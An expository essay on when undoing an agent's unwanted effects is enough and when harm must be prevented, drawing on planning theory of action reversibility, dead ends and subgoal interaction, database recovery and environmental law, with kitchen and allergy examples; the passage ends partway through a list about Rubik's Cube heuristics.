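# When cleaning up after a completed task is enough and when harm has to be prevented up front

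## What cleaning up and preventing mean

An agent, whether a person, a robot or a program, often changes more than its task requires. It can undo the unwanted changes afterwards or prevent them from happening. Three fields help answer when undoing them is enough: planning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal; database theory, which has long covered half-finished and mistaken updates; and research on the side effects of artificial agents. Anyone who runs AI agents faces this question when choosing between undoing their mistakes and making them wait for approval.

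A cook who leaves dirty pans in the sink during dinner can clean up by washing them after the guests have gone. But a cook who wants to serve a peanut sauce should prevent harm by asking beforehand whether any guest is allergic to peanuts.

An allergic reaction is often worse than a dirty pan, but severity doesn't fully explain the difference between the two cases. Reactions range from mild symptoms in the mouth to anaphylaxis, which can kill without immediate treatment with epinephrine (adrenaline), according to *A systematic review and meta-regression of the knowledge, practices, and training* of food service staff. A voluntary US registry listed 63 deaths from food-induced anaphylaxis between 1994 and 2006, and 46% of them followed food from a restaurant or another food service. But suppose the guest gets nothing worse than an itchy mouth for a quarter of an hour, while the tidy cook has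 catered a wedding and has two hundred greasy pans to wash. Most people would rather have the itch than spend the night washing pans. Even so, the tidy cook can get every pan clean without anyone going without anything in the meantime, while the careless cook can't undo the itch.

The two cases differ in three ways. Washing a dirty pan makes it clean again, but nothing can undo eating a sauce. The pan is also about as easy to wash at midnight as at nine, while anaphylaxis, as *Food allergy safety* defines it, is "rapid in onset and may cause death", so a treatment that would have worked at once may come too late. Finally, the dirty pans are in plain view, whereas the other cook learns of the mistake only when the guest starts to react.

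### States, actions and plans

Planning theory has a vocabulary for stating such differences exactly. The version here is a simple and widely used notation with the name STRIPS, in the form that *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) sets out. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment; any fact outside the set is false. An *action* has *preconditions*, which are facts that must be true, or must be false, before an agent can take it. It also has effects, in two lists: the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives the state

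$$\gamma(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{DEL}(a)) \cup \mathrm{ADD}(a),$$

that is, strike out the deleted facts, then write in the added ones. A *goal* is a set of facts that must all be true at the end, and each of them is a *subgoal*. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, each of them possible when its turn comes, that leads from the initial state to one containing every fact in the goal.

A kitchen with two actions is enough to show how this works:

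| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| fry | clean pan, egg | omelette | clean pan, egg |
| wash | no clean pan | clean pan | nothing |

The initial state is {clean pan, egg}. Frying turns it into {omelette}, and washing turns that into {omelette, clean pan}. If the goal is only the omelette, frying is a complete plan and the pan stays dirty. If the goal also includes the clean pan, the only plan is to fry and then wash. "Clean pan" is true at the start, false after frying and true again after washing, and only its final value counts towards the goal.

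No action in this example adds an egg, so the egg can't be restored. Using it was the point, so its loss doesn't count as damage. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), an early attempt to build harm avoidance into planning programs, describes some resources as "legitimately consumed in the service of a goal". It also lists the assumptions of the classical version of the theory, which are that the agent has complete and correct knowledge of the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action is indivisible and has effects the agent can predict. The case of the allergic guest violates two of these assumptions, because the cook didn't know about the allergy and the guest's body keeps changing even when the cook does nothing.

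### Cleanup and prevention

*Cleanup* is action that an agent takes after a task, or after someone finds an error, to remove unwanted effects. *Prevention* is a check, a limit or a change of plan that stops an unwanted effect before it occurs. Weld and Etzioni have a formal counterpart for each. Write $W_0$ for the state of the world when the agent gets its orders, $W_1, \dots, W_n$ for the states after each of its $n$ actions, and $C$ for a condition such as "this file is compressed". The rule *dont-disturb(C)* requires, for every object that $C$ could be about, that

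$$\text{if } C \text{ holds in } W_0, \text{ then } C \text{ holds in } W_j \text{ for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n.$$

The rule *restore(C)* is weaker. If $C$ holds in $W_0$, it must hold again in $W_n$, but it may be false at any point in between. The rule does not apply where the goal itself requires $C$ to be false. Under either rule, the agent is responsible only for changes it makes to the initial state, so a file that was already uncompressed can stay uncompressed.

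The two rules differ in priority as well as timing. An agent that can free disk space only by deleting valuable files should refuse, because *dont-disturb* overrides the user's orders. The job in turn takes priority over tidiness, so an agent should go ahead even if the only way to do the job leaves one file uncompressed. This ranking is a proposal about how agents ought to behave, and the logic does not require it.

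Prevention in this scheme happens while the planner is still choosing actions. Before it adds an action to the plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each *dont-disturb* rule. If it finds a conflict, it can show that the effect was already true at the start, arrange the circumstances so that a conditional effect does not occur, or make the rule hold in some other way. If none of these works, it must reject the action and look for another. The choice of action can matter even when tidiness is the only concern. If two actions would both reach the goal but one would leave a mess that nothing can remove, the planner has to avoid the mess by choosing the other action.

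People tend to think of a backup as a precaution, but it is usually preparation for cleanup, because it lets someone restore a file after it has been deleted. Whether a measure counts as prevention or preparation for cleanup depends on which effect is unwanted. In Weld and Etzioni's example, every file must be either on the disk or on tape, so their planner may delete *paper.tex* to free space only after archiving it. The archiving is prevention if the unwanted effect is the loss of the last copy, but preparation for cleanup if the unwanted effect is that the file is missing from the disk, as it is for most backups.

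Software can prepare to recover from errors by keeping copies of earlier states or by keeping a log of actions, a distinction Colombo and Pace draw in their survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*. Copies use a lot of storage, and a log helps only if one knows how to reverse each action in it.

People with food allergies rely on both prevention and preparation. *The role of pediatricians in the diagnosis and management of food allergy* describes strict avoidance as the mainstay of long-term management. Injectable epinephrine is the first-line treatment once anaphylaxis begins. Avoidance often fails. In one patient registry, nearly two-thirds of adults and nearly half of children averaged at least one food-related reaction a year. An injector, like a backup, does not prevent the accident, but it makes treatment available.

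### Restoration and compensation

Cleanup can either return the affected part of the world to exactly its earlier state, which is *restoration*, or bring it to a different but acceptable state, which is *compensation*. Any unwanted effect that remains after either is the *residue*. In the notation above, let $V$ be the set of facts that make up the affected part of the world, $s$ the state before the mess and $t$ the state after the cleanup. The cleanup is restoration if $t \cap V = s \cap V$. Washing the pan is restoration when $V$ contains only "clean pan".

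Whether a reversal counts as restoration or compensation depends on what $V$ contains. Colombo and Pace describe a mistaken bank transfer that the bank reverses for a fee. The fee is residue, so this is compensation. They add that even without a fee, the transfer and its reversal distinguish the account from one that never took part in a transfer. The free reversal is restoration if $V$ contains only the balance, but compensation if $V$ also contains the account's history. Neither choice is wrong in general, since a customer may care only about the balance, while a lender who reads the statements may care about the history.

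A refund is compensation for much the same reasons. In Colombo and Pace's example of an online bookshop, a cancelled order leaves no trace while everything is still inside the shop's own computers. Once the shop has booked a delivery with an outside carrier, it can only take a further step to counteract the booking. The customer may pay a cancellation fee if the carrier can still stop the parcel, and otherwise gets an apology. Even a full refund doesn't undo the wait and the correspondence.

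Compensation is sometimes the better choice even where restoration is possible. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, a founding paper on database updates, recalls the bookkeepers' rule that one never alters the books. A bookkeeper who finds an error annotates it and adds a correcting entry. The books then remain a complete history of the business, including the wrong entries, which auditors want to see.

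Environmental law developed nearly the same distinctions independently of computer science. The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/EC* (2004), on environmental damage, requires operators to act without delay when damage is imminent and to remedy damage that has occurred. For water, protected species and habitats, the remedy has three parts. "Primary" remediation returns the site to its baseline condition, or towards it. Where that falls short, "complementary" remediation provides a similar level of natural resources, at another site if necessary. "Compensatory" remediation covers "interim losses", which run from the date of the damage until primary remediation has taken full effect. It consists of extra improvements to habitats or water, not payments to the public, and the longer the recovery takes, the more of it the operator must provide. The baseline is the condition that would have existed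 without the damage. It can differ from the "earlier state" in the definition of restoration, because a young wood, for example, would have gone on growing.

Restoring something to "exactly its earlier state" does not undo the directive's interim losses. These occur during the *interim period*, the time from the harmful action to the end of the cleanup. For example, people who could not fish a poisoned river for three summers have still lost that fishing after the fish return.

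(A warning about words: Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, use "compensation" for something else, the use of spare components or data to mask an error while the system keeps running.)

### Tidying and repair

Cleanup can mean tidying after a task that went as planned, such as washing the dishes, or repair after something went wrong, such as giving a refund. The two differ mainly in what the agent knows.

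An agent that tidies up can predict the mess because its own actions cause it. Weld and Etzioni's planner therefore plans the cleanup before the agent acts. It first finds a plan for the main goal, then checks that plan's actions for effects that break a *restore* rule and adds a goal to undo each one. If it runs out of ways to achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and tries the next. It checks the cleanup actions in the same way, since wiping the countertop may drop crumbs on a clean floor.

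Repair can't start from the plan, because the error was not in it. Avižienis and colleagues separate fault prevention, which keeps faults from occurring, from fault tolerance, which keeps faults from interrupting the service. Within fault tolerance, a system can return to an earlier state or move forward to a new sound one only after an error is detected. Such errors are routine. Gray estimated that even with very careful management, at least one transaction in a hundred would fail because somebody entered the wrong data or lacked the authority. He described double-entry bookkeeping, which records every amount twice, as a way to make calculations self-checking.

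Tidying and repair both require an available action that removes the effect without unacceptable harm to anything else. Repair also requires somebody to notice the error, and the delay before anyone does is part of the interim period. If a backup can restore a file in a minute but nobody misses the file for a month, its users have worked without it for just over a month.

### The claim to be tested

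Is cleanup enough whenever all of the following hold?

- The agent can remove the unwanted effect, either completely or down to a residue that the people concerned accept. This depends largely on whether its actions are reversible.
- Removing the effect spoils neither the task nor later work. Nobody should wash the pan with the omelette still in it.
- The mess breaks no rule that has to hold at every moment, including the moments before the cleanup.
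- The harm of the interim period is tolerable to those who bear it.

Repair also requires that someone notice the harm in time. Even if cleanup is enough when all the conditions hold, it does not follow that prevention is necessary when one of them fails. Cleanup might still be the better choice if preventing the mess would be worse than the mess itself.

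## When an action can be reversed

An agent can restore something only if there is a way back. In STRIPS terms, an action $a$ is *reversible from a state* $s$ if some sequence $\pi$ of available actions leads back to $s$ from $\gamma(s,a)$, the state after $a$:

$$\gamma(\gamma(s,a),\pi)=s,$$

where $\gamma(t,\pi)$ is the state that results from taking the actions in $\pi$ one after another, starting in $t$. The sequence can have any length, and it need not retrace the agent's steps. It does have to bring back every fact that was true in $s$ and remove every fact that wasn't.

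By this definition, frying an egg in the two-action kitchen is irreversible, because no action there adds an egg. Suppose the cook can also eat and go shopping:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | omelette | nothing | omelette |
| buy | shop open, no egg | egg | nothing |

An action is reversible or irreversible only from a particular state, so calling it "reversible" without naming the states is incomplete. For example, suppose a cook fries an egg and no action can open or close the shop that sells eggs. If the shop is open, frying takes the cook from {clean pan, egg, shop open} to {omelette, shop open}, and the cook can return exactly to the start by eating the omelette, washing the pan and buying an egg. The cook can't get back if the shop is closed.

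### One undo for every case, or one for each

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) presents a general framework based on two separate choices: which starting states to consider, and whether the same undo sequence must work from all of them. The definitions below follow *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021). The letter $\varphi$ stands for any condition on states, such as "the shop is open".

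- An action is *$\varphi$-reversible* if there is a way back from every state that satisfies $\varphi$ and in which an agent can take the action. Different states may need different sequences.
- It is *uniformly $\varphi$-reversible* if one and the same sequence leads back from all of those states.
- It is *universally reversible* if there is a way back from every state in which an agent can take it, and *universally uniformly reversible* if one sequence works from all of them.
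- It is *universally irreversible* if there is no way back from any state in which an agent can take it.

Frying is $\varphi$-reversible when $\varphi$ is "the shop is open", and it would be universally reversible if the shop never closed. It isn't uniformly reversible even with the shop open, because the way back depends on the starting state. Suppose there is already an omelette on the table when the cook starts to fry. The state records only whether there is an omelette, not how many, so frying leads to {omelette, shop open} just as before. To get back, the cook now has to wash the pan and buy an egg without eating. Eating first, as in the earlier case, would leave no omelette, although there was one at the start.

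The undo failed because the action merged two different starting states into one. From that state, a fixed sequence of actions leads to only one result, so it can't restore both. A uniform undo for a set of states can therefore exist only if the action never sends two of them to the same state.

Chrpa and colleagues describe an easier case, in which a truck drives from A to B on a one-way road. If one-way roads also lead from B to C and from C to A, the truck can undo the trip by driving back through C. This works whatever the truck is carrying and wherever the other packages are, because only the truck's position has to be restored. But if a truck can enter a location only when that location is free, another truck parked at C blocks the detour. Whether the drive to B can be undone this way then depends on whether C is free, even though the original trip didn't involve C.

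The example follows from a general result about actions that change only variables their preconditions fix. Such an action has a universal uniform undo exactly when some undo involves only those variables. An undo that needs any other variable to have a particular value will fail in states where it has a different one.

### Saving the old value

Overwriting is an everyday example of merging states. A thermostat set to 20 degrees shows 20 whether it was at 17 or 23 before. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, use this as a quick test. If an action changes a variable and its precondition doesn't fix that variable's earlier value, no single undo is guaranteed to work from every state, even with unlimited resources.

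Strictly speaking, setting the thermostat is still reversible, even universally, because from 20 degrees one action leads to 17 and another leads to 23. By the same reasoning, deleting the only manuscript of a novel is reversible, since some sequence of keystrokes would type it in again, but nobody knows which sequence. In *On Reversing Actions*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber distinguish reversing an action from ordinary planning because in planning the goal is known, while the state to get back to is generally unknown.

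Saving the old value first removes the difficulty. If the thermostat stores its previous setting before changing it, the two cases end in different states, "20, previously 17" and "20, previously 23", and the rule "return to the stored setting" is right in both. In practice, an overwrite is reversible only if the old value survives somewhere the agent can find it, which depends on what somebody did beforehand. Many systems that people call reversible are reversible only because their designers prepared them in this way.

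When a thermostat stores its previous setting, it overwrites the one stored before, so after two changes it can go back only one step and the original setting is lost. A log avoids this by saving each setting in a new slot, so an agent can reverse its changes one by one, as far back as the log goes.

### Finding out whether an action is reversible

Some actions are easy to recognize as reversible, such as loading a package, which can be undone by unloading it. But deciding in general whether an action is reversible from every state that meets a given condition is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem's description. Every known method for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case.

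The proof reduces planning to reversibility by adding one extra state and two actions to any planning problem. "Start" leads from the extra state to the problem's initial state, and "finish" is possible only where the goal holds and leads back to the extra state. The only way to undo "start" is to reach the goal and then finish, so "start" is reversible exactly when the planning problem has a solution. A quick general test for reversibility would therefore also quickly decide whether any planning problem has a solution. The problem stays hard even if we look only for short undos. Morak and colleagues showed that checking for undos of polynomial length is harder than looking for plans of polynomial length.

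Programmers usually write general actions, such as "load any package into any truck", and testing each of these once would be more convenient than testing it for every package and truck. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, studies this version of the problem. If the condition on states can be any sentence of first-order logic, reversibility is undecidable, so no program can determine it correctly in every case. With a fixed set of objects it becomes decidable but may take exponential memory. The most demanding form of reversibility, which requires one undo that always works, is the easiest to check. It brings the problem back down to PSPACE, because such an undo can't touch anything outside the action's own precondition.

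Chrpa and colleagues use the same restriction as a shortcut. To check the truck's trip from A to B, they ignore the packages and look only at the map. If the map has no route back to A, the full problem has none either, and the trip is universally irreversible. If there is a route, it works in every state. The method is fast when the precondition involves few variables, but it can't settle some actions that fall between these two cases, such as one where undoing it depends on whether C is free.

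For harder cases, researchers use programs built for other purposes to check whether an action can be reversed. The number of states in which an agent could take the action grows exponentially with the number of facts, so Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, avoid listing them all and looking for a way back from each. They translate the problem into contingent planning, where the starting state is unknown and a planner has to find a branching plan that works for all the possibilities. They tested this on standard competition problems and on an application that manages cloud computers, and found that contingent planners were often effective. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set Programming with Quantifiers* (2022) uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver searches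 for sets of facts that satisfy them. Adding quantifiers suits the definition of a uniform undo, which says that *there is* a sequence that works *for every* state.

### When outcomes are uncertain

So far each action has had one result. When an action can have several outcomes, undoing it requires a *policy*, a rule that gives the action to take in each state, rather than a fixed list of steps, because the next step depends on what happened. Med, Chrpa and colleagues distinguish two grades of reversibility in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*. An action is *weakly reversible* if, after each of its possible outcomes, some policy can lead back to the original state, though it may fail to. It is *strongly reversible* if some policy is sure to lead back eventually. This guarantee assumes fairness, meaning that if the agent keeps repeating an action, each of its possible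 outcomes will eventually occur.

Their example is a room with a door and a window. Airing the room opens both. Closing the door sometimes fails, but one can try again. Closing the window sometimes breaks it, and a broken window can't be repaired. Airing the room is therefore only weakly reversible, because breaking the window makes it impossible to return the room to its original state.

Now suppose the window breaks only in a draught, when the door is open. Someone who keeps trying the door until it closes, and then closes the window, is certain to get both closed. Closing the window first could break it. But closing the door first restores the starting state only if the door was closed to begin with. If the door was open, it ends up closed, and the only action that opens it also opens the window. From that starting state, airing the room is still only weakly reversible.

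A coin toss can be undone by tossing again until the coin shows its original side, so tossing is strongly reversible from both heads and tails. But no single policy works for both starting states. A policy that stops at heads is wrong if the coin started on tails, and one that keeps tossing after either result never stops. As with the thermostat, undoing the action requires remembering the original state.

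Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, worked out how hard the two grades are to check. Weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete, no harder than when the outcomes of actions are certain. Strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, which means that any method must take exponential time on some problems. If one policy also has to work for all starting states, the exact difficulty is unknown, but the problem is EXPTIME-hard and in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can verify in exponential time. The gap is hard to close because the ways back to two different starting states may pass through a common state, where a policy that looks only at the current state can't tell which of the two to aim for.

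For someone deciding whether to rely on cleanup, an action's grade of reversibility matters more than whether it is reversible at all. If an action is only weakly reversible, cleanup may fail, and the theory doesn't give the probability that it will.

### What the way back costs

Canonaco and colleagues assign a weight to each action and ask whether an agent can return to its earlier state with a total weight of at most $k$. For weak reversibility, they find the successful route with the lowest total weight from each outcome, then take the highest of these totals. For strong reversibility, they take the highest total weight that can occur under the policy.

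They illustrate this with an agent that shops online. Every action costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. When the agent tries to add an item to the cart, it either succeeds or finds that the item has just become unavailable. It can undo the first outcome by removing the item and the second by searching again to find a candidate. Each takes one step, so adding an item has a guaranteed reversal budget of 1. Once the agent has placed an order, getting back to the full cart costs more. If the shop hasn't shipped the item, the agent has to cancel the order, search again and add the item to the cart, which costs at least 3. If the shop has shipped it, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling, which brings the cost to at least 12.

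But adding the item may fail, and then the agent has to search and try again, perhaps many times. Under the fairness assumption it will eventually succeed, so placing an order is strongly reversible, but the cost of reversing it has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues distinguish this case from reversals with a finite worst-case cost, and suggest that an agent ask a person before acting when no acceptable limit exists. That may be too strict when the odds are known. If each attempt independently had a 90% chance of success, undoing a shipped order would cost about 12.2 on average, hardly more than the minimum. Their model contains no probabilities, so it treats this case the same as one in which nearly every attempt fails.

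They then tested all 1,871 actions in a set of standard planning problems, looking for a single undo policy that works from every state. For 900 actions they found at least a weak one. Of these, 383 had a guaranteed undo with a finite worst case, and 506 had a guaranteed undo for which the search found no finite limit. Another 158 actions were universally irreversible, and the tests left 813 undecided. Undos with a finite worst case nearly always took one action and never more than two. These proportions are weak evidence about actions in general, since 504 of the 506 cases with no finite limit came from one of the twenty problem domains. The search also considered only undos confined to the variables in the action's precondition, so it may have missed easier or safer ones.

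Luck isn't the only thing that can make a way back expensive. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving the same disc back undoes any move, so the whole puzzle is reversible. Let $T(n)$ be the number of moves that it takes to return a finished stack of $n$ discs to its original peg. The largest disc has to move at least once, and it can move only when all the others are on the third peg. The player must therefore move the smaller $n-1$ discs out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones on top of it:

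$$T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 1, \qquad T(1) = 1,$$

which gives $T(n) = 2^n - 1$. That is 1,023 moves for 10 discs and 1,073,741,823 for 30. At one move a second, 30 discs take about 34 years.

If a Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes a billion moves to solve by hand, moving the stack back takes just as many. But if a crane could lift the whole stack from the first peg to the last, and not back, one action would take a billion moves to undo. Tipping a card index onto the floor is a milder example, since it takes much less time than putting the cards back in order.

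The puzzle also shows that a reversal budget for each action doesn't limit the total needed to undo a series of actions. Every ordinary move in the puzzle has a reversal budget of 1, but a long series of them can take the player 34 years away from the start. An agent that checks only whether it could undo its latest step may end up very far from where it began.

Finding the way back, by contrast, can be easy. In *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning*, Jonsson (2009) studied problems in which all variables are reversible, which roughly means that a variable and those it depends on can always return to their initial values from any values they have reached. If the dependencies between variables also contain no cycles, and each action changes a single variable, his planner finds a plan in polynomial time whenever one exists. Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw (2013) proved that without reversibility,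 deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete even when the dependencies contain no cycles. Reversibility helps because the planner can reset every auxiliary variable after using it, and so can start each part of the problem from the same position.

These plans can still be exponentially long. Jonsson's method stores recurring sequences as *macros*, which later sequences can use as single actions. For the Tower of Hanoi, a related version of the planner needs nine macros per disc, so with 30 discs, 270 entries describe a plan of a billion moves. A computer can therefore work out an undo plan in moments and write it down on a few pages, even when the plan is too long for anyone to carry out by hand.

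### Irreversible actions and dead ends

A *dead end* is a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. An irreversible action doesn't always lead to one. Frying the egg when the shop is closed is irreversible, because the cook can't buy another, but it makes the omelette that was the goal.

A reversible action can't lead from a state where the goal is still possible into a dead end, because the agent could go back and take the original route, though an irreversible action doesn't necessarily lead to a dead end either. In their paper on the door and window, Med and Chrpa point out that this is useful for agents that must act before they have finished planning, because a reversible step is safe in this sense even if it turns out to be the wrong one. The goal is only guaranteed to remain possible, since the way back may be as long as in the Tower of Hanoi.

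Whether a situation is a dead end depends on the goal. In a small example adapted from Jonsson, a locksmith can cut a blank key to fit either the front door or the back door, and neither cut can be reversed. If the goal is to open the back door, cutting the key for the front door leads to a dead end, while cutting it for the back door solves the problem. If the goal is to open both doors, even the blank key is a dead end, before anyone has done anything irreversible. A machine that turned a cut key back into a blank would remove all of these dead ends.

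Whether an action is reversible depends only on what actions are available, but whether a state is a dead end also depends on what somebody wants. An agent that refused every irreversible action would never create a dead end, but it would also never make an omelette when the shop is closed and the eggs can't be replaced. If it avoided only the dead ends for its own goal, it would make the omelette, but it might use the last egg in the house and leave none for somebody who wanted a boiled egg.

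### An egg, a backup and a message

Whether breaking an egg can be reversed depends on which facts the state includes. If the state records only that there is an egg, buying another one reverses the breakage. If it distinguishes one egg from another, and the broken egg was one that a child had painted for Easter, buying another won't restore it. Buying a new egg also doesn't restore the original state if that state includes the cook's money and no action earns any.

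One can go on adding facts in this way until nothing is reversible. If the state includes the time of day, or a log that nobody can shorten, then no action ever leads back to an earlier state. The definition is therefore useful only when it is limited, like restoration, to a chosen set of facts $V$, with the weaker requirement that

$$\gamma(\gamma(s,a),\pi)\cap V = s\cap V.$$

Much of the disagreement about whether an act is reversible is about what belongs in $V$. Daum and colleagues relax the definition in another way by also checking whether an agent can always return to a state at least as good as the old one. That would allow a cook to replace one egg with two.

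When a deleted file has a backup, whether the deletion can be reversed depends on whose actions count as available. An administrator with the right to open the backup may be able to restore the file with one command. For an employee without that right, the deletion is irreversible, unless the employee can ask the administrator, who may refuse, in which case it is weakly reversible. If somebody encrypted the backup and then lost the key, the contents are still on the tape, but no practicable sequence of actions would produce a readable file. Restoring a file exactly requires its data to survive, but that isn't enough. A deletion is probably also only weakly reversible if nobody has ever tried to restore the backup, even if its owner believes it works.

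A message that someone has read is harder to deal with than either. Most email programs let a reader mark a message as unread, which restores the flag, but the reader still knows what it said. Reading is therefore reversible if $V$ contains only the contents of the mailbox, but not if $V$ includes what people know, since no ordinary action makes a person forget on request. A system that allows recall can take back a sent message without a trace as long as the recipient hasn't opened it. After that, recall removes only the text, and the sender has to deal with any harm the disclosure does. This can happen even if the sender does nothing after sending the message, because the definition covers an undo that starts immediately, from the state the action left behind, and someone else may change that state before the sender notices the mistake.

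## When one goal can be finished without spoiling another

A cook who washes the pan after frying wants to end up with both a clean pan and an omelette. Being able to reverse the frying doesn't guarantee this, because reversing it in the earlier kitchen example included eating the omelette. The cook needs a way to achieve one part of the goal without undoing the other. Planning researchers call this problem subgoal interaction and have worked on it since the early 1970s.

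### Kinds of subgoals

In *Macro-Operators*, Korf (1985) studied when a program can solve a problem one subgoal at a time, as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's early General Problem Solver did. This method works only if the subgoals can be ordered so that the program never has to undo an earlier subgoal to achieve a later one. Subgoals are *serializable* if such an order exists and *non-serializable* if not.

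Independence is a stronger property. The distance to a subgoal is the smallest number of actions that would achieve it. Subgoals are *independent* if no action changes the distance to more than one of them. An agent can then find the shortest plan for each subgoal separately and carry out these plans in any order. The combined plan is also as short as possible, because each action can reduce only one distance, and only by one.

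Barrett and Weld later classified serializable subgoals by how many orders for achieving them work. Subgoals are *trivially serializable* if every order works, and *laboriously serializable* if some orders work but so many fail that a planner choosing blindly will often have to go back and try another.

*Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans* (Nau, 1993) gives an example of subgoals that are trivially serializable but not independent. John lives two miles from a bakery and two miles from a dairy, and the two shops are one mile apart. He can buy the bread and the milk in either order, and he can buy the second without giving up the first. But walking to the bakery also brings him closer to the dairy, so visiting both shops in one trip takes five miles of walking, while two separate trips take eight.

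The Tower of Hanoi is an extreme case of laborious serializability. Its subgoals are to get each disc onto the last peg. Working from the largest disc down succeeds because each disc can stay on the last peg once it gets there. Any other order puts some disc on the last peg before a larger one, and the smaller disc then has to move away to let the larger one in. With ten discs, only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders works.

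### The Sussman anomaly

The best-known example of subgoals that interfere with each other is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, whose planning program made it famous. It involves three toy blocks. Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. An agent can move only one block at a time, and that block must have nothing on top of it. The agent can put it on the table or on another block that has nothing on top.

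| Move | Starting with "A on B" | Starting with "B on C" | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | B onto C | |
| 5 | A onto B | A onto B | |

An agent that starts with "A on B" takes C off A and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again before it can move B. Starting with "B on C" takes a single move, but C is still on A, so A ends up at the bottom of a stack of three and the agent has to take B off again to reach it. The shortest plan switches between the subgoals. It clears A, which only "A on B" requires, then puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

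According to Nau, the five moves that start with "B on C" were the best plan that earlier planning procedures could produce. They still reach the goal because every move in this world is reversible, and the wrong order adds only two moves, so the anomaly matters only to someone who cares about efficiency. If each block stuck wherever the agent put it, both wrong orders would lead to a dead end after at most two moves, while the shortest plan would still work.

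Sussman's program, HACKER, first planned as if it could achieve the subgoals independently. It then looked for errors in the plan and corrected them with a set of debugging methods. This resembles letting an agent act and then repairing the damage, except that HACKER repaired a plan, and a mistake in a plan does no harm until somebody carries it out.

Korf judged that HACKER and its immediate successors could work only on problems where independence is "a good first approximation". Most of the successors rearranged the actions that each subgoal needed on its own, but couldn't add new ones to resolve a conflict. Rearranging is enough for the three blocks because the shortest plan contains only moves that one subgoal or the other needs, but it fails when resolving the conflict takes extra moves.

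Another response was to put off deciding the order. A *partial-order planner* collects the actions it needs and orders two of them only when they would interfere. With the three blocks, it needs to move C to the table, B onto C and A onto B. A block can't be moved while another is on top of it, so C has to move before B is put on it, and B before A is put on it. This leaves only one order, which is the shortest plan. In *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, Minton, Bresina and Drummond compared a partial-order planner with a similar one that fixes the order at once. The partial-order planner never had more plans to search through and could have exponentially fewer, but whether this saved time depended on how it searched.

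### What the interaction depends on

Adding one subgoal removes Sussman's anomaly. Korf pointed out that an agent can solve every block-stacking problem of this kind one subgoal at a time if the subgoals include putting the bottom block on the table. For the three blocks, the subgoals are "C on the table", "B on C" and "A on B", and achieving them in that order never undoes an earlier one. Korf concluded that the conflict came from the choice of subgoals, not from the world of blocks itself.

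A graph shows why the extra subgoal helps. *An Analysis of Conjunctive Goal Planning*, a thesis on problems with reversible actions and finitely many states, represents each state as a point and each action as a line between two points. The states in which a subgoal holds form one or more connected regions. An agent can move within a region without losing the subgoal, but to reach another region it has to give the subgoal up temporarily. To reach the whole goal without giving up the subgoal, the agent must therefore achieve the subgoal in a region that also contains a state where the whole goal holds.

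For example, "B on C" is true in only three arrangements of the blocks:

- B is on C, with C and A both on the table.
- A is on B and B is on C, which is the goal.
- B is on C and C is on A.

Moving A once turns the first arrangement into the goal, so these two form a region. The stack with A at the bottom is a region of its own, because only B can move there. Putting B on C right away leads to that stack, while putting C on the table first leads to the region with the goal.

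Kambhampati, Ihrig and Srivastava (1996), in *A Candidate Set based analysis of Subgoal Interactions in conjunctive goal planning*, argued that the layout of the world's states is not enough to describe how subgoals interact, because whether two subgoals interfere depends on the plans an agent considers for each. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* therefore defines trivial serializability relative to a class of plans. Two subgoals are trivially serializable if the agent can extend every plan in the class for one subgoal into a plan for both.

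Suppose a rocket can fly only once and has to deliver two parcels. A planner that can add steps only at the end of its plan might solve the first subgoal with "load parcel 1, fly, unload parcel 1". It then can't extend the plan to deliver parcel 2, because the rocket has already flown. A planner that can also insert steps in the middle can add "load parcel 2" before the flight. The same subgoals are therefore trivially serializable only for the planner that can insert steps.

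Plans that leave more open take more work to handle, and this flexibility ends when the agent acts. Once the rocket has taken off with one parcel, even the most flexible planner can't load the other.

### Rubik's Cube and planned disruption

Reordering the subgoals doesn't help with Rubik's Cube. Korf observed that once some of the small cubes are in place, a solver generally has to move them again to position the others, and that every published solution did this. There are two technical exceptions. The single subgoal "solve the cube" is trivially serializable because there is no other subgoal to spoil. A series of subgoals of the form "get one move closer to the solution" is also serializable, but nobody can tell whether a move achieves one of these without an exhaustive search or an enormous table. The cube is therefore non-serializable for any subgoals that a solver can readily recognize.

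One might still hope to measure progress. Korf tested this on the smaller 2×2×2 cube, which has 3,674,160 states, few enough for a computer to work out the shortest solution from each. No state is more than 11 moves from the solution, and the average distance is 8.76. Korf then tried four measures of how nearly solved a cube looks:

- the number of small cubes with both the right position and the right orientation
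- a score that counts position and orientation separately
- the number of neighbouring pairs that are correct relative to each other
- the total number of moves that the small cubes would need if each could move without regard to the others.

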